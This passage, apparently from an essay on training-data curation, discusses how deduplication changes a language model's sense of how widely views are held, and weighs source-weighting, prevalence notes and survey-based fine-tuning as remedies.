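Distributional pluralism is a sensible goal for simulating a survey or describing public opinion, but a bad one for answering factual questions. If a tenth of the population believes that inspectors took bribes, a chatbot shouldn't accuse them in a tenth of its answers, but it should be able to tell a user roughly how many people believe the accusation.

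Nicole Meister and colleagues found in 2024 that models could describe a group's distribution of opinions more accurately than they could reproduce it by answering as members of the group. A developer might therefore be able to teach a model how common each view is as a fact about the world, without relying on the proportions of views in the training text.

### Other ways to preserve prevalence

A developer could reduce the weight of only those texts with evidence of a shared origin. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 texts favor rebuilding, and investigators trace 8,500 of those 9,000 to one company. The 8,500 would count as one text and the other 500 would keep their full weight, so the share in favor of rebuilding would fall from 90% to 33%. A majority of independently written texts would keep its full weight.

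This option is the fairest to people who happen to agree, but it favours anyone who seeds a narrative across sites with no visible connection to each other. In the bookstore experiment described earlier, discounting copied sources gave more accurate answers in a database. Nobody seems to have published a study of a language model trained on text weighted this way.

Another option is to keep one text and attach a note on how common its claim is, such as "about 40 independent sources make this claim". Alrashed and Orabona come closest by storing their count of datasets with each document. But they don't show the count to the model, and it measures agreement between datasets, not between people.

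Their results are also a reason not to treat a low count as a sign of poor quality. The Arabic dataset ArabicWeb24 was the best single dataset for training, even though almost 94% of its documents remained after deduplication against the other datasets.

It is unclear whether such notes would teach a model how common a view is. The model might learn to repeat the number when asked, but give the claim no more probability than it would after training on any other single text. Seeders could also put imitation notes in their articles, so a developer would need a marker that ordinary web text can't contain. The number would be only as accurate as the method for deciding which sources are independent.

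**Surveys.** The most direct approach is to teach a model what surveys have found. In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on US survey results, which brought the models' predictions closer to people's answers, including on surveys not used in training. This makes surveys the best tested of the three approaches, although the experiment measured predictions of opinion and did not use collapsed training text.

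Surveys can include people who never post online, and someone seeding a narrative can't change the results by publishing more articles. But surveys cover a limited number of questions, mostly in countries with established polling, and opinions change after the interviews. Surveys could help a developer correct a model's estimate of public opinion on abortion or voting rights. A local issue such as a small bridge will usually have no survey, and the web texts may be the only record of what residents think.
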